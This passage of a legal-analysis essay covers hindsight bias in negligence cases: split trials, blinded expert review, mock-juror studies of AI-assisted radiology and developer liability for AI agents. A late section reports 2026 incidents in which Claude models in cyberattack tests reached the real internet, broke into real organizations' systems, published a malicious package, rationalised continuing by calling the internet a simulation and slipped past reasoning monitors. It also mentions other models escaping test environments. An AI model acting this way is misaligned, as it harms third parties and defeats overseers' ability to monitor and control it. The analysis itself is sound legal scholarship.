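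Jurors in an ordinary split trial still know that there was an accident. In 1989, Wexler and Schopp proposed splitting the trials of psychiatrists sued after their patients had become violent. Peters describes the proposal as delaying the evidence about damages. Kamin and Rachlinski interpret it as a more radical plan to keep jurors from learning of the violence until they have decided whether the psychiatrist was negligent. They write that this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but that it would be unprecedented and very hard to do.

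Jurors in a split trial can still guess what happened. Psychiatrists aren't sued when a patient goes home and does well, so jurors who hear days of testimony about whether a patient was dangerous will assume that the patient hurt someone. An injured plaintiff may also have to testify in the first stage, perhaps from a wheelchair. Conklin adds that jurors might blame the defendant for a visible injury that has nothing to do with the case.

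In 1998, Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler proposed reducing hindsight bias by hiding the defendant's choice from the jury. Suppose a food processing plant must decide whether to treat its waste with a chemical that makes bacterial infections less likely but cancer more likely. Either choice could lead to a lawsuit, so jurors couldn't infer the plant's choice from the lawsuit alone. They would decide which choice was right and only then learn what the plant did. The same method could work for a physician choosing between two dangerous treatments, but not for one who missed a tumor, because patients don't sue over a tumor that the physician found in time.

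Ordinary bifurcation helps defendants. Zeisel and Callahan reported in 1963 that defendants won 34% of unified trials and 56% of split ones. In a mock trial that Horowitz and Bordens ran in 1990, plaintiffs won 87.5% of the time when jurors heard everything together and 62.5% when the trial was split. Smith and Greene also found in 2005 that defendants won more often in split trials. The plaintiffs who won in Horowitz and Bordens's split trials received larger awards, but awards would have to be 40% larger for plaintiffs as a group to recover as much as in unified trials.

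In a 2011 article in The Jury Expert, doctoral student Matt Groebe used a version of the drawbridge case to test whether jurors in a split trial judge as a foresight group would. In the foresight group, 41% of students wanted to require an operator. Among students who knew about the flood but not how severe the damage was, 54% found the city liable, compared with 95% of those who learned the full extent of the damage.

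Bifurcation removed about three quarters of the gap. The remaining difference, between 54% and 41%, wasn't statistically significant, so Groebe concluded that bifurcation had eliminated hindsight bias. That conclusion is too strong, because a real difference of 13 points may remain.

The three groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of the probability of a flood. Learning about the damage therefore seems to have made students more willing to hold the city liable without making the flood look more foreseeable. This effect is closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias.

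Groebe's second experiment supports this reading. All the mock jurors read the split version of the trial. Some first read about a flood that did little damage and then described the most likely damage to the plaintiff's store, and 52% of them found the city liable. Others first read about a disastrous flood in Nashville and then described the worst damage they could imagine, and 76% of them found it liable. Lawyers could therefore still influence what jurors imagine in a split trial, and Groebe advises lawyers on both sides to do so.

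### Blinded review

Jurors will guess that something went wrong, but in a blinded review, an expert assesses a medical decision without knowing the outcome or which side requested the review. If the dispute is over an X-ray, it has to be mixed in with ordinary ones, so that the reviewing radiologist reads it as the defendant did, as one of many that are mostly normal. Removing the patient's later history isn't enough, because a radiologist who receives a single X-ray from a lawyer will search it for something a colleague missed.

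Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues of earlier mammograms from patients who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Blinded reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of cases, but the figure was 75% when reviewers knew about the later findings. In a malpractice suit, an expert who knows the diagnosis could therefore sincerely testify that a tumor was visible on a mammogram when a blinded colleague would have missed it.

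One blinded reviewer is not enough, because competent radiologists often disagree. Brady describes a study in which three experienced radiologists blindly reread 60 CT scans. Their new readings differed in a major way from a colleague's earlier report 26% of the time, and from their own earlier report 32% of the time. Suppose 40% of competent radiologists would notice a particular tumor. A single reviewer has a 40% chance of finding it and making the defendant look careless. With five independent reviewers, the chance that at least four find it is about 9%.

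If most blinded reviewers miss a tumor, it is hard to argue that the defendant was careless to miss it. Finding the tumor doesn't prove negligence, though, because reviewers can't tell from the image alone how carefully the defendant examined it. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can examine an X-ray diligently, follow every proper procedure, and still miss an abnormality that an average colleague would have found.

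Blinding is also possible when the dispute is about treatment. A reviewer could receive the patient's chart only up to the moment of the decision. The reviewer would then judge the care without knowing the outcome, like the Dutch physicians who rated the abdominal pain case with no outcome given. Those physicians were almost twice as likely to call the care adequate as those who read about a bad outcome.

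### Rules that avoid the judgment

In *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), Rachlinski concluded that no procedure can fully remove hindsight bias from a jury's estimate of what was foreseeable. He put more hope in rules that make the estimate unnecessary or exclude the most prejudicial evidence.

One such rule is to judge defendants by custom. The jury asks whether the defendant did what others in the same field were doing, and the answer doesn't depend on whether harm followed. American malpractice law has traditionally treated compliance with medical custom as a complete defense, while in most other negligence cases it is only evidence of reasonable care. Rachlinski proposes that courts defer to custom more widely.

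Judging negligence by custom disadvantages people injured by a common but careless practice. Learned Hand warned in another opinion that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. Rachlinski accepts that customs can be poor guides, for example when the people at risk don't know about the danger or can't bargain with the business that creates it. Hindsight can also still influence the expert witnesses when custom is the standard.

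Corporate law goes further with the business judgment rule, which protects officers and directors from liability for merely negligent business decisions made in good faith. Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered a similar standard for physicians in 1994 but recommended bifurcation instead. Under a good-faith standard, jurors would not have to decide what a reasonable physician would have foreseen, but a patient harmed by an incompetent physician who acted in good faith would receive nothing.

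A third rule concerns precautions taken after an accident. If the city hires a bridge operator after the flood, American courts generally won't let the bakery use the hiring to prove that the city was negligent beforehand. The rule prevents jurors from treating a lesson learned from the flood as something the city already knew. It also deprives them of evidence that is sometimes relevant, and Rachlinski warns that excluding it may be an overreaction if the effect of hindsight is small. The rule can't eliminate the bias, because the jury still knows about the flood.

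Judges could apply similar reasoning to computer animations of accidents. In a 2006 experiment that Conklin cites, hindsight bias was more than twice as large when people saw an animation as when they read text with a diagram.

Some scholars would instead raise the plaintiff's burden of proof, from showing that negligence is more likely than not to showing it by "clear and convincing" evidence. Rachlinski objects that this offsets the effect of the bias without removing the bias itself. Under the higher standard, a juror whose confidence in the plaintiff's case has risen from 40% to 60% because of hindsight would correctly find for the defendant. But a juror who was 60% confident without the influence of hindsight would also find for the defendant, and that plaintiff would lose a good claim.

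Korobkin and Ulen suggest wider use of strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts then don't have to judge a defendant's care by deciding what was foreseeable, and injured people don't lose good claims, but careful defendants have to pay. Peters would have courts first test more even-handed changes, including bifurcation, unanimous verdicts and explaining the burden of proof at the start of the trial.

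Rachlinski adds that courts have protected defendants from hindsight much better when juries decide the case than when judges do. Suits against people who manage money for others usually go to a judge. In 1931 a New Jersey court penalized an estate's executors for not selling its shares before the 1929 crash. The court declared that even the general public knew that "a crash was almost sure to occur". According to Rachlinski, only legislation freed this area of law from hindsight bias.

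## Judging liability after an AI incident

When an AI system checks the same scan as a radiologist, it leaves a record of its findings, which a jury may later compare with the radiologist's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment on how people make that comparison. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in malpractice suits against a radiologist. In one suit, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

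Some participants read that an AI system had assisted the radiologist and had either found the abnormality or missed it. For others, the story didn't mention AI. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. Some participants learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it marks as clear that contain a problem. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, this information reduced the share of participants siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it doesn't.

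Some of the extra blame for overruling the AI may be justified. The radiologist had the AI's finding before the patient came to harm, so jurors can consider it without using hindsight. The AI also analyzed the scan without information about the outcome, like an expert in a blinded review, so its finding is some evidence that the bleed was visible.

The weight the finding deserves depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 3,000 scans contain a bleed, and the AI flags 90 of those and 145 of the 2,900 clean scans. Only 90 of its 235 flags are correct, or 38%, so a radiologist who examines a flagged scan and sees nothing has some reason to overrule the AI. The jurors, however, know that the flag in their case was one of the 90 correct ones.

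Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up by the same team, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after an AI system had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. The radiologist's conclusion and the harm were the same in both cases.

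A second reading is extra care, so jurors had a legitimate reason to be more lenient. But the team didn't test why jurors were more lenient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court. Patients would then have unnecessary follow-up tests.

These experiments show how an AI finding shifts blame, but they can't measure hindsight bias because every patient came to harm and there was no foresight group. If a study with such a group found that learning about the bleed increased blame more when the AI had flagged it, that would suggest AI records make hindsight bias worse.

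### How the description changes what was foreseeable

A missed bleed is a familiar medical mistake, but the developer of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, may be sued over a sequence of events that nobody had imagined. In such a case, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it.

Suppose an agent could injure someone through any of 1,000 chains of events, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. The chain that occurs will have looked negligible beforehand, but the yearly probability of some injury was about 1%. In court, the plaintiff will emphasize the 1% and the developer the 1 in 100,000.

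*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that schedules operations at a hospital. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that the error arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it.

In most American states, judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty. If a judge requires the plaintiff to show that the AI's exact error was foreseeable, the case may end before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that courts accept at this stage that autonomous agents can foreseeably injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended). His proposal covers only personal injury, and the plaintiff would still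 have to prove breach and causation.

Abungu argues that unpredictability shouldn't excuse developers from liability, because they accepted it in exchange for performance. They chose complex neural networks over simpler models that people can interpret, and they chose to let agents act without step-by-step instructions. This argument is strongest when the developer had a workable alternative. Abungu acknowledges that developers often reject simpler models because they are less accurate, and for some tasks the only alternative to an opaque agent may be no agent.

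A broad description of the harm may also reduce hindsight bias. Everyone knew before the accident that an agent could hurt someone, so learning that it did adds little information. The German judges in Oeberst and Goeckenjan's study showed the bias only when asked about the specific harm.

Even with the broad description, a jury deciding breach must still judge how likely the harm was and which precautions were worth taking. Abungu would leave this stage unchanged. He notes that courts already try to avoid hindsight there and considers juries well equipped for the task. The flood study gives reason to doubt this, because most participants still found the city liable after being told to ignore hindsight. Abungu's reform would therefore send more cases to the stage where hindsight bias distorts judgments most. Dismissing good claims early is no solution, but the reform would be safer alongside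 a procedure that reduces the bias.

### Warnings and the incentive not to look

Suppose a developer's staff recorded 200 concerns about a model before its release, and one of them described the failure that later injured someone. In court, that concern will look like a clear warning, just as learning how the Gurkha war ended changed which facts Fischhoff's students thought important. The developer will reply that nothing distinguished this concern from the other 199 at the time.

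Showing that the concern was one of 200 isn't always a good defense. If each concern had a 1% chance of leading to a $5 million injury, the expected loss from ignoring it was $50,000. If a $20,000 investigation of each concern would have prevented the injury, the developer should have investigated all 200 under the Hand formula. If each investigation cost $80,000, the developer could reasonably have investigated none of them. The jury should therefore consider what a careful developer would have done with the whole list, rather than how striking one item looks now.

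In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. He thinks the broad standard of reasonable care suits a technology with so many uses, and that negligence accounts for the technology's public benefits better than strict liability does.

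The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that negligence law can't cover a harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He also found no case in which a developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

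Ramakrishnan would make some of these cases easier to prove by extending res ipsa loquitur to AI models. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, the jury could infer negligence from that behavior without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care. But a model that fails once in 10 million conversations will fail about 100 times in a billion, so a single failure may be weaker evidence of carelessness than a sponge left in a patient.

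Ramakrishnan is more worried about how liability affects research on risk. A developer that tests its model thoroughly can use the results to show that it was careful. But the same results can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A company that cares only about its own finances may therefore prefer not to look for risks. This is a familiar problem with toxic chemicals, but he considers it especially serious for AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks.

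Hindsight bias gives developers another reason to keep quiet, since employees who expect a jury to single out one concern from 200 may avoid writing concerns down. Strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because evidence of wrongdoing could still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that cause harm without having hired independent investigators. Ultimately, he wants regulators to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

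### The Claude incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a set of accidents in which the order of events is unusually clear. Anthropic was testing the ability of its Claude models to carry out cyberattacks. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

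The models broke into the systems of real organizations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, the earliest from April. In September, it disclosed a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

The affected organizations might not be able to win a negligence suit. Ramakrishnan notes that American tort law offers no redress when a model enters a database without causing tangible harm, even if the owner must spend money to respond. Abungu's proposal wouldn't help them either, because nobody suffered a personal injury. The incidents are still useful for practicing how to separate foresight from hindsight.

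Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. But negligence also covers what a reasonable developer should have known, and the general danger was obvious. A model instructed to attack computers could do damage if it reached real ones, which is a good reason to seal off the test environment. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every route to the internet before the tests could have prevented the incidents.

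Anthropic compiled that list after learning what had gone wrong, so the check may look more obvious now than it did then. But a sealed environment depends on having no outside connection, so this setting was central. The check would also have taken little effort compared with the possible damage, so even someone who thought a mistake unlikely could have seen that the check was worthwhile.

It is harder to argue that Anthropic should have foreseen how the models would behave once they were online. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behavior before, but the two examples it gives come from models newer than the one in the January incident. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a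 task that had no permitted solution.

Anthropic has since built a test of this kind, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. A test could therefore have revealed the problem, but because Anthropic designed this one after seeing the failure, the result doesn't show that a reasonable developer would have thought of such a test in January.

The risks that developers should have foreseen changed during the year. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began its own review two days later, and on July 30 it urged other developers to do the same. A developer that ran similar tests in August without checking for an internet connection had much less excuse than one that did so in January. It is fair to expect developers to learn from an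 accident, but judging the January test by what everyone knew in August would be hindsight bias.

The April incidents are harder to judge. The record of the January incident already existed, and a plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have read it. Anthropic could reply that it had a vast number of records. Its July search covered 141,006 test runs and found only six in which a model had broken into real systems. But that search used AI and found all three incidents within about a day, which suggests that looking would not have taken much effort, at least by July.

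Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4. In that incident, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions online. The testers knew about the connection, so the relevant question would be whether they took enough care over what the model might do with it.

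### What dated records can prove

A risk assessment written before an accident shows what the developer believed when it made its decision. It can record the estimated probability of a harm, the precautions the developer considered, and why it rejected some of them. Because the people who wrote it didn't know the outcome, it gives the jury something close to a foresight group's answer.

But the assessment doesn't prove that the estimate was reasonable. A developer that tests only for minor faults will have an excellent record until something serious happens. The absence of a warning also doesn't prove that nobody was worried, since fear of liability may have kept people from writing it down. Two state laws that Ramakrishnan cites partly counteract this fear. California requires large developers to publish their procedures for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and New York requires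 them to put safety protocols in writing.

Plaintiffs and defendants can both cite the same safety testing as evidence. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, which Ramakrishnan also describes, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. A dated test report could show what the company tested and when, but the jury would still have to decide whether the testing was enough.

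Explanations written after an accident are less reliable. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning and that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing the task.

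Investigators can rerun an AI model from the same point in an incident, which gives them evidence they can't get from a human defendant. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later reran the model, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the good ending may have been luck. Anyone who judged the model by that ending alone would have rated it too highly, which is outcome bias in the defendant's favor.

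### AI systems as reviewers

A person who knows how a case ended can't unlearn it, but a language model can assess the same case in a fresh session without the outcome, as long as the case wasn't in its training data. If the file already includes the outcome, a court might instead give the model the whole file and tell it to ignore the outcome.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested how well models follow an instruction to disregard a known outcome. The main experiment used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate sessions, models estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what had happened and after reading that it had occurred. In the second case, they were instructed to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone.

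Fischhoff's students still gave higher estimates when he told them to ignore the outcome. Jhang, by contrast, found slightly lower estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the study's confidence level, the average fall was at least 0.3 points in the configuration with the weakest result and at least 2.4 points in the one with the strongest.

The instruction lowered some models' estimates. Without it, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. Asking this version of Gemini for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its hindsight estimates, relative to its foresight estimates, by about 4.5 points.

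These results don't show that a model could judge negligence fairly. The situations were public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and none involved deciding whether someone had been careless. A model that lowers its estimates too far after learning of a harm would also be unfair to plaintiffs. Jhang cites a contrasting 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

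Withholding the outcome is safer than asking a model to ignore it, but the rest of the file may give the outcome away. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured the effect of such clues by giving four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asking them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time with a reconstruction of what staff knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% with summaries that one of the four models had written from the later records, and 45.3% with the histories that doctors had written for the patient's discharge.

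Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left these gaps essentially unchanged. A doctor who knows that a patient had bleeding in the gut may choose to mention black stools, which points to the diagnosis without naming it. Part of the gap may not come from hindsight, because the reconstruction lacked the history that a doctor takes at the bedside, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Still, a court that wants a blinded review, by a person or an AI, should supply the notes that existed at the time of the decision, not a later summary with the diagnosis deleted.

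The same advice applies to AI incidents, where reviewers should work from the original logs, not the developer's later report. But even original logs can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that the internet was simulated.

When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, they were much more likely than the original to correctly conclude that it came from a real system. Hindsight can't explain the difference if the copies didn't know how the incident ended. But they hadn't seen the earlier statement that there was no internet access, so they weren't judging from quite the same position as the original.
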